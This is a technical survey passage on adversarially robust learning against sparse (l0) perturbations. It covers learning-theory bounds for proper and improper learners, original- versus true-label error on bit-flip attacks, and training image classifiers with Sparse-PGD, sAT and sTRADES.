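With more examples the learner would succeed on this small class, so Montasser and colleagues combine versions of every size into one class. They change each classifier so that it errs on the inputs of all the other versions. The combined class still has VC dimension 1. For every sample size and every proper learner, there is a distribution on which some classifier in the class has zero robust error, but the learner's robust error exceeds 1/8 with probability at least 1/7.

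An improper learner can avoid the problem. In the version with 300 inputs, always answering +1 has zero robust error, but this rule is not in the class. A majority vote of any three different classifiers produces it, because at most one of them answers −1 at any point.

### Whether sparse attacks allow the counterexample

Montasser and colleagues state the result for balls around each input under a distance on ℝ^d, with l-infinity as their example. The construction needs infinitely many disjoint balls, each with infinitely many points. The l0 balls around (1, 1, …, 1), (2, 2, …, 2), (3, 3, …, 3) and so on meet these conditions when d is greater than 2k, because any two centres differ in all d coordinates. The counterexample therefore also applies to sparse attacks. It still holds when coordinates must stay between 0 and 1, since the centres can use the values 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on.

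These classifiers are artificial, however, because they err only at isolated points. Montasser and colleagues left open whether proper learning also fails for neural networks of practical interest. The example shows that finite VC dimension alone does not guarantee that adversarial training generalises, but not that it fails on a particular architecture.

*Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) gives a sufficient condition for proper learning. Each classifier has a set of inputs at which the attacker can change its answer. A proper learner succeeds if the collection of these sets and the class of classifiers both have finite VC dimension. Truncated linear classifiers meet this condition because the signs that determine their robust errors also determine where an attack can change the answer.

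Another possible remedy for errors at isolated points is to smooth the classifier. *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance* runs RERM once against a slightly larger perturbation set than the attacker's, then gives each input the majority label in a small neighbourhood. The guarantee compares the smoothed classifier's robust error with the best robust error under the larger set. Smoothing takes the classifier outside the class. The paper proves that proper learners, which must stay inside it, can fail even under this easier comparison, at least for Euclidean balls.

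### Counting a finite number of perturbations

When every pixel is either black or white, an attacker with budget k can reach only a finite number of inputs:

|U| = C(d, 0) + C(d, 1) + … + C(d, k)

For small k, log|U| grows roughly like k log(d/k). With d = 784 and k = 10, |U| is about 2.3 × 10²², so its natural logarithm is about 51 and its base-2 logarithm is about 74.

Attias, Kontorovich and Mansour (2022), in *Improved Generalization Bounds for Adversarially Robust Learning*, analysed attackers with a limited number of possible changes to each input. One of their bounds grows slightly faster than v|U|/ε², which would be hopeless here. They also prove that the VC dimension of the robust loss is at most of order v log|U|. When some classifier in the class has zero robust error, a single run of RERM therefore needs on the order of

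v log|U| / ε

examples, up to further logarithmic factors. For ten flips among 784 pixels and ε = 0.1, this is about 740v with the base-2 logarithm, before constants.

*Robust Empirical Risk Minimization with Tolerance* (2022) gives a short proof of a similar bound. Together, n examples and all their perturbations make up at most n|U| points. By Sauer's lemma, the class can label these points in at most (en|U|/v)^v ways, and each labelling fixes the robust errors on all n examples. The class can therefore produce every pattern of robust errors only if

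2ⁿ ≤ (en|U| / v)^v

For ten flips among 784 pixels, this limits n to about 82v.

Montasser and colleagues point out that a proper learner sometimes cannot avoid the logarithm. In their construction, every perturbation set must contain a separate exceptional point for each classifier that errs there, so larger sets allow more inputs. Ten flips among 784 pixels allow a class of VC dimension 1 whose robust loss has dimension 75, close to the limit of 82. They also allow a version of the counterexample with 84 inputs, on which a proper learner can fail with as many as 28 examples.

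For linear classifiers, the ordering argument from the previous section can do better. Flipping pixel i changes the score by wᵢ(1 − 2xᵢ), which is linear in the weights. The signs and order of these d changes determine which flips the attacker should make, and one more inner product determines whether they succeed. The budget k again drops out of the count. This extension is new and unpublished, like the two-stage count on which it relies. For linear classifiers without an intercept on 784 binary pixels, the two methods limit the VC dimension of the robust loss as follows:

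| Budget k | Inputs the attacker can reach | Limit from counting inputs | Limit from ordering the flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 785 | 12,000 | 24,000 |
| 10 | 2.3 × 10²² | 64,000 | 24,000 |
| 100 | 5 × 10¹²⁸ | 343,000 | 24,000 |

The growth with k in the third column therefore comes from the counting method, not from the difficulty of learning linear classifiers. If coordinates can take any real value, |U| is infinite and the finite-set bound gives no guarantee.

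### Voting instead of choosing one classifier

Montasser and colleagues also proved in 2019 that an improper learner succeeds on every class of finite VC dimension, whatever the perturbation set. When some classifier in the class has zero robust error, their learner works in three steps:

1. Run RERM on every subset of the training sample of a certain size, which is proportional to v.
2. Collect all permitted perturbations of the training examples, and group together those on which all the resulting classifiers agree. This leaves a finite number of groups even when the perturbation sets are infinite.
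3. Use boosting, which repeatedly gives more weight to the groups that earlier choices got wrong, to select classifiers whose majority vote is right on every group.

The vote is right on every perturbation of every training example. It depends on only a small part of the sample, because each selected classifier came from a small subset. The other examples can therefore act as a test set, and since the vote is right on all of them, its robust error is unlikely to be large.

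This learner needs about v·v*/ε examples, up to logarithmic factors. The dual VC dimension, v*, is the largest number of classifiers for which every possible combination of answers is produced by some input. It is of order v for linear classifiers but can be as large as 2^(v+1) − 1 (2,047 for v = 10), so the bound can be exponential in v. The learner also runs RERM on the order of n^v times. *Adversarially Robust Learning* (2022) still described the gap between the known upper and lower bounds as potentially infinite.

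In August 2026, Montasser reduced the number of examples to order

(v + log(1/δ)) / ε

with a much simpler learner. It repeatedly picks a number t between n/4 and n − 1, draws t examples with replacement from the first t in the sample, and runs RERM on them. The output is a majority vote of the resulting classifiers. This is a form of bagging, a standard method of training classifiers on random resamples of the data and combining their answers.

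Voting helps because the attacker needs one perturbation that fools at least half of the members at once, instead of one that exploits a single classifier's weak points. Montasser's proof starts from any fixed rule φ that assigns one permitted perturbation φ(x) to each input x. Applying the classifiers to φ(x) instead of x does not raise the VC dimension above v, so by classical results, a typical run of RERM rarely errs at φ(x). This also holds for the rule that always picks the perturbation that fools the largest share of runs, because that rule depends on how all possible runs behave and not on the outcome of any one run. On an average example, the worst perturbation therefore fools only a share of runs of order v/n, up to a logarithmic factor.

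The number of RERM runs is proportional to v* + log(1/δ). Montasser proves that learners that access the class only through RERM cannot avoid a dependence on v*. For every v, there are classes with v* = 2^(v+1) − 1 on which any such learner that uses fewer than v* runs can have robust error above 1/5 with probability at least 1/3, however many examples it has. In ordinary learning, by contrast, a vote of three classifiers is enough to reach the optimal rate.

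In the proof of the lower bound, the training data leave so many candidates for the perfect classifier that fewer than v* runs are unlikely to return it. For any such set of returned classifiers, there are two inputs with opposite correct labels, and every classifier in the set gives the same label to both. No combination of the classifiers' answers separates these inputs, so the learner has to guess. The perturbation sets were constructed for this proof and are not l0 balls. For linear classifiers, the upper bound is only on the order of d runs.

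### The leave-one-out argument

A month later, Hanneke and Shaeiri reached the same rate with a shorter proof. Their method, which they call binomial bagging, keeps each training example with probability 1/2, runs RERM on the kept examples, and takes a vote over all 2ⁿ possible subsets.

Take n examples on which some classifier in the class makes no robust errors. For each example, train the vote on the others and check whether the attacker can fool it on the one left out. Let q be the number of times the attacker succeeds. Hanneke and Shaeiri prove that q is at most 60v for every n and every perturbation set.

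For each of the q failures, let zᵢ be a perturbation of the left-out example xᵢ such that the vote is wrong on zᵢ. The proof then counts subsets of the training sample in two ways.

1. Half of the 2ⁿ subsets omit example i. These are the subsets that form the vote trained without it. Since this vote is wrong at zᵢ, at least half of its members are wrong there, which is at least a quarter of all 2ⁿ subsets. On average over all subsets, RERM therefore errs on at least q/4 of the q fixed perturbations. It can never err on more than q, so at least 1/16 of the subsets must lead to q/5 errors or more.
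2. By Sauer's lemma, the class can produce at most (eq/v)^v patterns of errors on the q fixed perturbations, provided q is at least v. Some pattern with at least q/5 errors must therefore come from at least 2ⁿ / (16(eq/v)^v) subsets.
3. If a subset contains example i, RERM is right on every perturbation of that example, including zᵢ. Every subset that produces the pattern must therefore omit all the examples on which the pattern has an error. There are at least q/5 of these, so at most 2^(n − q/5) subsets can produce it.

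Combining the last two steps gives

2^(q/5) ≤ 16 (eq / v)^v

The left side grows exponentially with q and the right side only polynomially. At q = 60v the left side is already larger, so q must be below 60v. For example, if v = 1 and q = 60, the left side is 4,096 and the right side is about 2,610.

The calculation does not depend on the size of the perturbation set. The attacker's freedom affects only the choice of the perturbations zᵢ. Once these are fixed, the proof applies Sauer's lemma to q points instead of to every input the attacker could reach. This would not work with a single run of RERM, because the attacker could choose a different zᵢ for each classifier.

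If the examples are drawn independently from the same distribution, testing on a left-out example is equivalent to testing on a fresh one, so the expected robust error of a vote trained on n − 1 examples is at most 60v/n. For a class with v = 784 and 60,000 examples, this bound is 0.78, so the guarantee is weak at the size of MNIST. Hanneke and Shaeiri aimed for a simple proof rather than the smallest constant.

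To obtain a bound that holds with high probability, they train votes on initial parts of the sample of many different lengths and take a majority of those votes. If no classifier in the class has zero robust error, step 3 fails because RERM may err on its own training examples. The learner then records what share of the runs answers +1 and uses held-out examples to choose the share at which the final classifier should also answer +1. This gives the error bound from the previous section, which in general corresponds to a number of examples of order

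(v + log(1/δ)) / ε²

This rate and the faster one that applies when zero robust error is attainable are the same as in learning without an attacker. No learner can improve on them for all perturbation sets, because those include the case where the attacker cannot change anything. Montasser's result for the general case is weaker by a factor of log² n. Exact binomial bagging is impractical because it needs 2ⁿ runs. When zero robust error is attainable, a random selection of subsets is enough, and the number needed for each vote is again of order v* plus logarithmic terms.

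Some classes can also be learned properly. Hanneke and Shaeiri's condition is that there is a finite p such that, for any collection of classifiers from the class, some member of the class agrees with the majority wherever fewer than a fraction 1/p of the collection disagree with it. The number of examples needed then grows like p·v·log p. The counterexample fails this condition for every finite p, because a large collection of its classifiers can have only a tiny fraction disagreeing with the majority at each exceptional point, but no member of the class avoids all exceptional points.

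### What the rates mean for a sparse attacker

For a given class, the worst-case number of examples stays of order v at every budget k, provided the learner may vote. This holds for arbitrary real values as well as for binary pixels. A larger budget can make learning easier, as when the attacker can change every coordinate. The worst-case result does not determine how the number varies with k for a particular class, and Hanneke and Shaeiri leave open the general problem of finding the optimal number for each pair of class and perturbation set.

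The rates do not account for the amount of computation, which can be prohibitive. Montasser's learner is efficient only if RERM is. For linear classifiers on binary pixels, the trainer can find the worst flips by sorting, and can find suitable weights by linear programming if zero robust error is attainable. No comparable method exists for neural networks. *Geometrically Constrained Learning I* (2026) also cites two works from 2019 that construct problems for which robust learning is computationally harder than ordinary learning.

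The budget can also affect how much computation robust learning takes. In *Reducing Adversarially Robust Learning to Non-Robust PAC Learning*, Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro build a robust learner from one that handles only clean data. The number of times it runs the ordinary learner grows with log|U|, and they prove that methods of this kind cannot avoid this growth. For k flips among d pixels, log|U| is again roughly k log(d/k).

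If adversarial training replaces exact RERM, the proof no longer applies directly. Step 3 requires each classifier to correctly classify every permitted perturbation of its own training examples, including those the training attack missed. A vote of networks trained with a weak attack therefore has no guarantee against the full l0 ball. The VC dimension of large networks is another obstacle, since it can far exceed the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. Hanneke and Shaeiri suggest testing whether a vote of adversarially trained models generalises better, but their theorem does not predict the size of any benefit.

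A small excess error is of little use if even the best classifier in the class has a high robust error. For example, changing one coordinate is enough to flip the prediction of any ordinary linear classifier on ℝ^d with a nonzero weight. If the labels are balanced, the theorem therefore guarantees only a robust error close to 50% for this class. Truncation helps because it provides classifiers with lower robust error, not because it reduces the number of examples needed.

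RERM also requires the learner to know the perturbation set. As with truncated classifiers, overestimating the budget is safer than underestimating it, but the guarantee is then relative to the best robust error at the larger budget, which may be much higher.

*Adversarially Robust Learning with Unknown Perturbation Sets* (2021) studies learners that do not know the perturbation set but can submit a classifier and an example to a perfect attacker. The attacker either returns a perturbation that fools the classifier or confirms that none exists. One of the paper's learners corrects its classifier after each successful attack and stops when no attack on the training examples succeeds, much like idealised adversarial training. The number of examples it needs grows with the Littlestone dimension, the number of mistakes an opponent can force on a learner that receives examples one at a time. This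 dimension is infinite even for threshold rules on the real line, and therefore for linear classifiers on ℝ^d with an intercept. A second learner needs a number of examples that depends only on v and v*, but the number of attacks it requests still depends on the Littlestone dimension. A real sparse attack such as Sparse-RS is weaker than the perfect attacker because it can miss successful perturbations.

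### Why some distributions still need more examples

Schmidt and colleagues showed that an l-infinity attack can raise the number of examples needed on Gaussian data from one to roughly √d. This is compatible with the 2026 results, which limit the number needed on the worst distribution for each class. Linear classifiers in d dimensions have v = d, so for a fixed error the limit is of order d with or without an attacker. The Gaussian distribution is much easier than the worst case and needs far fewer than d examples even under attack.

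Sparse attacks may also increase the number of examples needed to learn a particular distribution, even though they do not change the worst-case rate. The large gaps between robust training and test accuracy in experiments are compatible with the theory, because those experiments trained a single model, while the general guarantee is for a vote among several models. In all of these results, an answer is correct if it matches the label of the original input. The theory changes if the classifier must give the true label of the altered input, which may differ once the attacker has changed enough coordinates.

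## Learning when the attacker flips bits

When every coordinate is 0 or 1, as with the yes-or-no features of a malware detector, a sparse attack flips at most k bits. These flips can change the correct label. The number of examples a learner needs depends heavily on whether the classifier must then predict the new label.

### Two definitions of robust error

Suppose a true concept c gives the correct label, 0 or 1, of every possible input, and the learner outputs a classifier h. The robust error in the earlier sections compares the classifier's answers with the label of the original input x:

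P( some z in B₀(x, k) has h(z) ≠ c(x) )

The alternative compares them with the true label of the perturbed input:

P( some z in B₀(x, k) has h(z) ≠ c(z) )

Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues call these the constant-in-the-ball and exact-in-the-ball risks in *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (2019). Plainer names are original-label error and true-label error.

A small conjunction shows the difference. Let c answer 1 when x₁, x₂ and x₃ are all 1, let the bits be uniformly random, and let k = 1. One input in eight has three ones, and the attacker can make c answer 0 there by flipping any of them. Another three in eight have exactly one zero, and flipping it makes c answer 1. The true concept therefore has an original-label error of 50%, whereas a classifier that always answers 0 is wrong only on the first eighth. Under the other definition the true concept is never wrong, and the constant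 classifier fails wherever the attacker can reach an input with three ones:

| Classifier | Original-label error | True-label error |
|---|---|---|
| The true concept | 50% | 0% |
| Always 0 | 12.5% | 50% |

Parity is more extreme. It depends on whether the number of ones among certain bits is odd, so flipping any one of those bits changes the answer. The true concept therefore has an original-label error of 100% at k = 1.

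The right definition depends on the application. Malware that an attacker has disguised is still malware, so a detector should keep the original label. For images, *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks*, Gourdeau's 2023 thesis, contrasts CIFAR-10, where classes such as boats and dogs are far apart, with MNIST, where a few strokes turn a 3 into an 8. True-label error makes more sense when many inputs lie near such a boundary. In practice, however, a learner cannot compute it on the training sample, which lacks the correct labels for the perturbed inputs.

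### One flipped bit

Gourdeau and colleagues proved in 2019 that, under true-label error, almost no class is learnable for all distributions, even at k = 1. Their simplest example uses dictators, which are concepts that copy one bit of the input. Suppose the first two bits are always equal in the data and the others are random. "Copy bit 1" and "copy bit 2" then give every example the same label, so no sample can show which is the true concept. If the attacker flips one of these two bits, the two concepts give different labels, so h's answer is wrong under one of them. The true-label errors of h under the two concepts therefore add up to at least 100%, so at least one is 50% or more. Ordinary learning is easy here, since both concepts have zero clean error.

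The argument extends to any class containing two concepts that agree on some inputs and disagree on others. Flipping one bit at a time from an input where they agree to one where they disagree must pass through an input z where they agree, with a neighbour one flip away where they disagree. If all the data are copies of z, the sample cannot distinguish the two concepts, and the attacker needs only one flip to reach an input where they disagree. The argument fails only for classes with a single concept, or with two concepts that disagree everywhere, in which case one example identifies the right one.

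Data consisting of a single repeated input are artificial, so the published proof uses a distribution under which every input is possible. Each bit that matters to either concept differs from its value in z with a probability that shrinks faster than any power of 1/d. A large enough sample would separate the concepts, but one of polynomial size is unlikely to.

### Why results for every perturbation set still hold

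The guarantees of Montasser and of Hanneke and Shaeiri hold even for single flips because they use original-label error and compare the learner only with the best classifier in the class. In the dictator example, flipping the copied bit makes a dictator wrong on every input, so even the best classifier in the class has an original-label error of 100%, and any classifier the learner outputs meets the guarantee. Classifiers outside the class cannot get below 50%, because the attacker can reach the same input from examples with opposite labels.

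The faster rate relies on zero robust error, which for bit flips requires any two inputs with different labels to be more than 2k flips apart. True-label error can be zero without this gap, because the true concept always has zero error. The learner is therefore measured against zero error even when the data do not contain enough information to reach it.

Redundant bits can reduce original-label error without reducing true-label error. If three bits always equal the label in the data, their majority vote has zero original-label error when the attacker can flip one bit. But if the true concept is "copy bit 1", the vote's true-label error is 100%, because flipping that bit changes the true label and leaves the majority unchanged.

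The proofs differ for the same reason. Under original-label error, a training example's label is correct for every point in its ball, and the 2019 learner of Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro uses this directly. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* points out that doing the same under true-label error would require knowledge from outside the sample.

One negative result of Gourdeau and colleagues applies under both definitions, but it concerns computation. The construction starts with a class that is computationally hard to learn, repeats every input bit 2k + 1 times, and appends the correct label as one extra bit. Without an attacker, learning is easy because the classifier can read the last bit. An attacker with k flips can change that bit, but cannot change the majority value among the copies of any input bit. A robust learner therefore has to solve the original hard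 problem using the copies. The number of examples needed does not depend on k in this construction.

### The logarithmic budget for conjunctions

The one-bit impossibility relies on distributions chosen to defeat the learner. Gourdeau and colleagues instead studied uniformly random inputs, using monotone conjunctions, which answer 1 when every bit in some fixed set is 1. Without an attacker, a number of examples proportional to d is enough to learn these. Under true-label error, a polynomial number is enough if and only if k grows no faster than log d.

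The negative half again uses two concepts that the sample fails to separate:

1. Take two conjunctions of 2k bits each, with no bits in common. A random input satisfies a given one with probability 4^(−k). If n is at most about 0.35 × 4^k, there is at least an even chance that no training example satisfies either, and all the labels are then 0 whichever conjunction is the true one.
2. At least half of all inputs have k or more ones among the 2k bits of the second conjunction. The attacker can turn the remaining bits into ones, which satisfies the second conjunction and almost always leaves the first unsatisfied.
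3. The two concepts therefore disagree within the attacker's reach on about half of all inputs, and h is wrong there under one of them. If the true concept is chosen at random between the two, the expected true-label error is at least about 10%.

At k = 10, the learner needs more than 360,000 examples, whether the input has 100 bits or a million, and each further flip multiplies that number by four. The 2019 paper showed only that the number is not polynomial for budgets above log d. *Sample Complexity Bounds for Robustly Learning Decision Lists against Evasion Attacks* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2022) gives the explicit exponential bound, 2^(κk) for any κ below 2 and large enough k. The bound also holds for every class that contains the monotone conjunctions, such as linear classifiers with an intercept. Under original-label error, however, the worst-case number of examples for linear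 classifiers need not grow with k.

The standard learner for conjunctions is enough for the positive half. It starts with the conjunction of all d bits and deletes every bit that is 0 in some positive example. It never deletes a bit of the true conjunction c, so its hypothesis h is 1 only where c is 1. The next step depends on the length ℓ of c.

If ℓ is at most a constant times log d, positive examples are common enough to learn from. With about 2^(ℓ+1) · log(d/δ) examples, the learner deletes every irrelevant bit with probability at least 1 − δ. Then h equals c on every input, so the attacker cannot cause an error however many bits it flips.

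If the conjunction is longer, the learner may never see a positive example, but this does no harm. A typical input has about ℓ/2 zeros among the relevant bits, more than the attacker can flip. Both c and h output 0 throughout the ball, so they agree even though h may contain many irrelevant bits.

When k is of order log d, these two cases cover all lengths. When k grows faster, conjunctions of about 2k bits are too long to learn exactly from a polynomial sample, but short enough that the attacker can satisfy them.

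For 784 bits, k = 9, a true-label error of 10% and 95% confidence, the polynomial sample size in the published proof is about 3 × 10²³. Replacing the proof's tail bound with exact binomial probabilities lowers this to about 650 million for the same learner. The lower bound at this budget is about 91,000, so the true requirement could be far smaller than either figure.

The positive result also covers non-uniform distributions that are log-Lipschitz, meaning that flipping one bit changes the probability of an input by at most a constant factor α. Uniform data have α = 1. The condition allows some correlation between bits but rules out the dictator example, where inputs with different first and second bits have probability zero. Black-and-white images fit the condition poorly, because a single white pixel in an otherwise black corner can make an image far less likely. A large α also raises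 the required sample size steeply, because the factor 2^(ℓ+1) becomes (1 + α)^(ℓ+1).

### Decision lists and other classes

A decision list is a sequence of rules such as "if x₂ and x₅ are 1, answer 0; otherwise, if x₇ is 0, answer 1; otherwise answer 0". Its width w is the largest number of bits in any one condition. Gourdeau and colleagues proved in 2022 that, for every fixed w, polynomially many examples are enough against log d flips under log-Lipschitz distributions. Decision lists include conjunctions, so the exponential lower bound for conjunctions also applies to decision lists, and the threshold is again log d.

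The proof shows that an ordinary learner becomes robust if its clean error is small enough. The inputs on which two decision lists disagree form a union of sets. Each set is described by a formula that requires several clauses to hold at once, where a clause is an "or" of at most w bits or their negations. The attacker needs to move an input into one of these sets. If the formula has many clauses that share no bits with each other, a typical input violates too many of them for log d flips to repair. If it has only a few, fixing the values of all the bits in a largest possible collection of such clauses shortens every other clause, because each contains at least one of these bits. The argument then repeats with width w − 1.

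The clean error required can be extremely small. For width 2 and uniform data, the constants in the proof put it below d^(−128). According to *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks*, separate arguments for width 2 and for lists without negated bits give much better bounds. Their sample-size exponent grows polynomially with w, whereas in the general case it grows exponentially in a polynomial of w. The result locates the threshold but gives no usable estimate of how many examples a developer would need.

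Other classes have no logarithmic threshold. Under a log-Lipschitz distribution, any two different parities disagree on at least a fraction 1/(1 + α) of inputs. If a learner outputs a parity with clean error below this fraction, it has found the true parity. That parity is correct at every budget under true-label error, although parity is the most fragile concept under original-label error. The thesis proves a similar result for majority functions on uniform data.

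In 2022 it was still open whether every ordinary learner that needs only polynomially many examples is also robust to log d bit flips on uniform data. All the classes that Gourdeau and colleagues had studied were consistent with the answer being yes.

### Asking for labels near the examples

Under true-label error, the learner lacks the labels of perturbed inputs, so an obvious remedy is to let it query them. *When are Local Queries Useful for Robust Learning?* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2022) considers two kinds of query.

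With a local membership query, the learner asks for the true label of a point near one of its training examples. For conjunctions on uniform data, the total number of examples and queries still has to grow exponentially with k. Unrestricted queries would make the problem easy because the all-ones input satisfies every monotone conjunction, and setting its bits to zero one at a time shows which bits the conjunction depends on. But a typical example is about d/2 flips away from all ones. A learner restricted to points near its examples must guess which of the many zeros to flip, and nearly every guess returns the label 0.

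A local equivalence query is more powerful. The learner submits a classifier and a training example, and an oracle either confirms that the classifier matches the true concept within distance λ of the example or returns a point where they differ. In the dictator example, one such query distinguishes the two concepts. When λ equals k, the learner can minimise true-label error on its sample, and many classes become learnable under every distribution. The number of examples needed depends on the VC dimension of the true-label loss, and the number of queries depends on mistake bounds such as the Littlestone dimension.

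If λ is even slightly smaller than k, the guarantee for all distributions fails for many classes, whatever the sample size. For example, suppose every training example is the all-zeros input, and consider two conjunctions of k bits that share no bits. Both label every point within k − 1 flips as 0, so queries cannot distinguish them. With k flips, the attacker can satisfy only one of the two.

This oracle resembles the perfect attacker from the previous section, except that it judges each perturbation by its true label. Gourdeau and colleagues regard queries to it as a form of adversarial training. In practice, someone would have to find and relabel the perturbations, and searching less than the attacker's full budget would leave the same gap as a small λ. For linear classifiers on real-valued inputs, the number of queries can be unlimited unless the attacker's changes have limited precision.

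### Concentration on product distributions

Larger budgets cause a problem that better learning methods cannot solve. Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, studied product distributions, in which all coordinates are independent. Their result covers coordinates with any range of values, so it is not limited to bits. It relies on an inequality of Talagrand: for any set A of inputs,

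P( x is within k changes of A ) ≥ 1 − e^(−k²/d) / P(A)

Taking A to be the set of inputs that the classifier gets wrong gives a lower bound on its true-label error. If the clean error is ε, the attacker can raise it to 1 − γ with a budget of

k = √( d · log(1/(εγ)) )

With 784 coordinates, 85 changes are enough to raise a classifier's error from ε = 1% on clean inputs to 99% under attack. With a million coordinates, it takes about 3,000 changes, or 0.3% of the coordinates. The number of training examples affects this result only by changing ε, and the argument does not apply to a classifier with no clean errors.

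The result holds because independent coordinates vary little in total. The number of ones among d random bits, for instance, is rarely more than a few multiples of √d from its average. More generally, any set that contains half the probability is within a few multiples of √d changes of almost every input. Suppose a small error set A has probability ε, and b is large enough that any set containing at least half of all inputs is within b changes of all but a fraction smaller than ε of inputs. Every such set then contains an input within b changes of A. The inputs more than b changes from A must therefore make up less than half of the total, and a second group of changes reaches A from nearly all of them.

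*Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019) shows that an attacker can exploit this in polynomial time on product distributions whenever the clean error is at least one over a polynomial in d.

The inequality also limits how much data can help. To keep the true-label error below 50%, the clean error must be below 2e^(−k²/d), which gets harder to reach as k grows. Diochnos and colleagues later showed that the number of examples needed is at least 2^(Ω(k²/d)), where Ω hides a constant factor. Their bound covers a wider range of classes than the one for conjunctions, but Gourdeau and colleagues note that it becomes informative only once k is around √d. For 10,000 bits and k = 20, k²/d is only 0.04, while the conjunction bound already requires hundreds of billions of examples.

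Mahloujifar and colleagues use true-label error in their main theorem, but the problem also arises under original-label error. If a classifier outputs 0 on half of a product distribution and 1 on the other half, the same inequality implies that changing a few multiples of √d coordinates can flip the output for nearly every input. Under original-label error, even a classifier with no clean errors can therefore be made to err on nearly every input. The attacker succeeds with a budget of order √d in the equal-signal Gaussian model for a similar reason, since the coordinates there are independent given the label.

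These results need not hold for natural images, because their pixels are strongly dependent. In the extreme case where all d bits are copies of one another, there are only two possible inputs, and an attacker must flip all d bits to turn one into the other. Images of different classes could likewise form well-separated groups. Mahloujifar and colleagues leave open whether image distributions are concentrated. They suggest that a smooth generative model could transfer the vulnerability from Gaussian noise to the images it produces. But a small step in the noise would usually change many of the image's pixels, so the resulting attack would not be sparse.

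The inequality is also weak at the budgets experimenters use. A CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 pixels, and for k = 20 the bound gives no information unless the clean error is above 68%, even assuming independent pixels. The success of 20-pixel attacks on these images therefore needs another explanation.

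## Training neural networks against sparse attacks

Most of the theory so far assumes that the trainer can find the worst perturbation of every training example. For a truncated linear classifier, this only takes sorting. For a neural network, the trainer has to use an approximate attack, which must be fast because it runs on every training image in every epoch. Much of the evidence comes from one group, Xuyang Zhong, Yixiao Huang and Chen Liu at City University of Hong Kong. Most of their experiments use CIFAR-10 and test against attacks that change at most 20 pixels.

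### Choosing pixels and values

A sparse attacker must choose which pixels to change and what values to give them. A CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 pixels, so there are about 5 × 10⁴¹ possible sets of 20 to change. A dense attacker avoids this choice by changing every coordinate a little, and the gradient usually gives a good estimate of how each small change affects the loss.

The gradient says much less about a full pixel change. Suppose that moving a greyscale pixel by v changes the network's margin by −2v + 3v². The slope at v = 0 is −2, so the linear estimate for v = 1 is that the margin falls by 2. In fact it rises by 1. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) proves that the error of such an estimate for one pixel is at most

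λC / 2

where C is the number of colour channels and λ limits how fast the gradient changes as the pixel moves. In the example C is 1 and λ is 6, so the bound is 3, which is exactly the error.

A linear estimate can be more useful for a dense attack than for a sparse attack of the same l2 length. Moving all 3,072 coordinates of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives a perturbation with a squared l2 length of 3.0, the same as a full change to one colour pixel. If the gradient has the same size g in every coordinate, the linear estimate predicts a margin loss of 96g from the dense attack but only 3g from the pixel change. With equal curvature, the estimate's possible error is the same for both attacks, so relative to the predicted loss it is 32 times larger for the pixel change.

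*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* also compares the gradient's estimate of the effect of changing one more pixel with the true effect. On nine CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, a public collection of robust models, the correlation ranged from 0.10 to 0.28. It was −0.09 on an ordinarily trained network, and −0.29 and −0.13 on two networks trained against sparse attacks, so the gradient was misleading on those two. These measurements come from just before the 1,000th step of a search. The gradient may be more useful in the first few steps, and training has only enough compute for those.

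### Sparse-PGD

Zhong, Huang and Liu (2024), in *Towards Efficient Training and Evaluation of Robust Models*, introduced Sparse-PGD (sPGD), a gradient-based attack that works well enough in a few steps to be useful in training. It writes the perturbation as a product, δ = p · m. The value tensor p holds a proposed change for every pixel and channel, and the mask m is 1 for the k pixels to change and 0 for all others. The attack repeats three operations:

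1. It moves the entries of p a fixed distance in the direction that raises the loss, then clips them so that every pixel stays between 0 and 1. This is the usual update for l-infinity attacks.
2. It updates the mask indirectly, because a choice between 0 and 1 has no useful gradient. Each pixel has a real-valued score, which the attack adjusts by an approximate gradient. The k pixels with the highest scores form the new mask.
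3. If the network is still correct and the mask has not changed for three steps in a row, the attack draws new random scores.

sPGD needs the restarts because many score changes leave the mask unchanged. For example, with k = 2 and scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.1 and −0.5, raising the third score to 0.7 keeps the same two pixels in the mask. The approximate gradient for a score is the pixel's proposed change multiplied by the gradient of the loss. This is the same linear estimate as before, so sPGD uses its least reliable information to choose which pixels to change.

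The value update has two versions. One changes only the values of pixels currently in the mask. The other, called "unprojected", also updates pixels outside the mask, so that they already have useful values if they enter it later.

To test the components of their attack, Zhong and colleagues ran it with k = 20 on a network trained against l1 attacks. An older attack, PGD0, which takes a dense gradient step and then projects the result back onto the l0 ball, reduced the network's accuracy to 49.4%. Splitting the perturbation into values and a binary mask weakened the attack, leaving accuracy at 58.0%. Adding the continuous scores lowered accuracy to 33.9%, and then adding random restarts lowered it to 18.1%. The step sizes had little effect.

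### sAT and sTRADES

The same paper uses sPGD in two training methods. sAT fits the network to attacked images with the ordinary cross-entropy loss. sTRADES adapts TRADES, a method developed for dense attacks, and minimises

CE(f(x), y) + β · KL(f(x), f(x′))

where f(x) is the network's vector of class probabilities for the clean image and x′ is the attacked image. The cross-entropy term CE rewards correct answers on clean images. The KL divergence measures how far the probabilities for the attacked image differ from those for the clean one, and β, usually 6, sets its weight.

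Both methods run 20 attack steps per image. sAT produced the 20-step network from the first section, which was 36.2% accurate under sAA at k = 20 and 84.5% accurate on clean images. The sTRADES network was 61.7% accurate under sAA and 89.8% accurate on clean images. The same two kinds of training with PGD0 gave accuracies of only 2.4% and 4.5% under sAA.

Random search needs more than 20 steps to be useful. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* considers a simple model in which 50 of 1,024 pixels help the attacker and the attack succeeds if it changes any ten of them. At k = 20, a random search that keeps only improvements needs about 300 steps on average. This is consistent with the results of Zhong and colleagues, who obtained almost no robustness by training with 20 steps of Sparse-RS. Beliaev and colleagues could train with Sparse-RS because they allowed it many more queries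 and rarely regenerated the attacked images.

The size of the training budget makes a large difference. These are the results for sTRADES when the test budget stays at 20 pixels:

| Training budget (pixels) | Robust accuracy under sAA |
|---|---|
| 20 | 34.0% |
| 40 | 39.7% |
| 80 | 54.5% |
| 120 | 61.7% |
| 160 | 60.2% |
| 200 | 55.5% |

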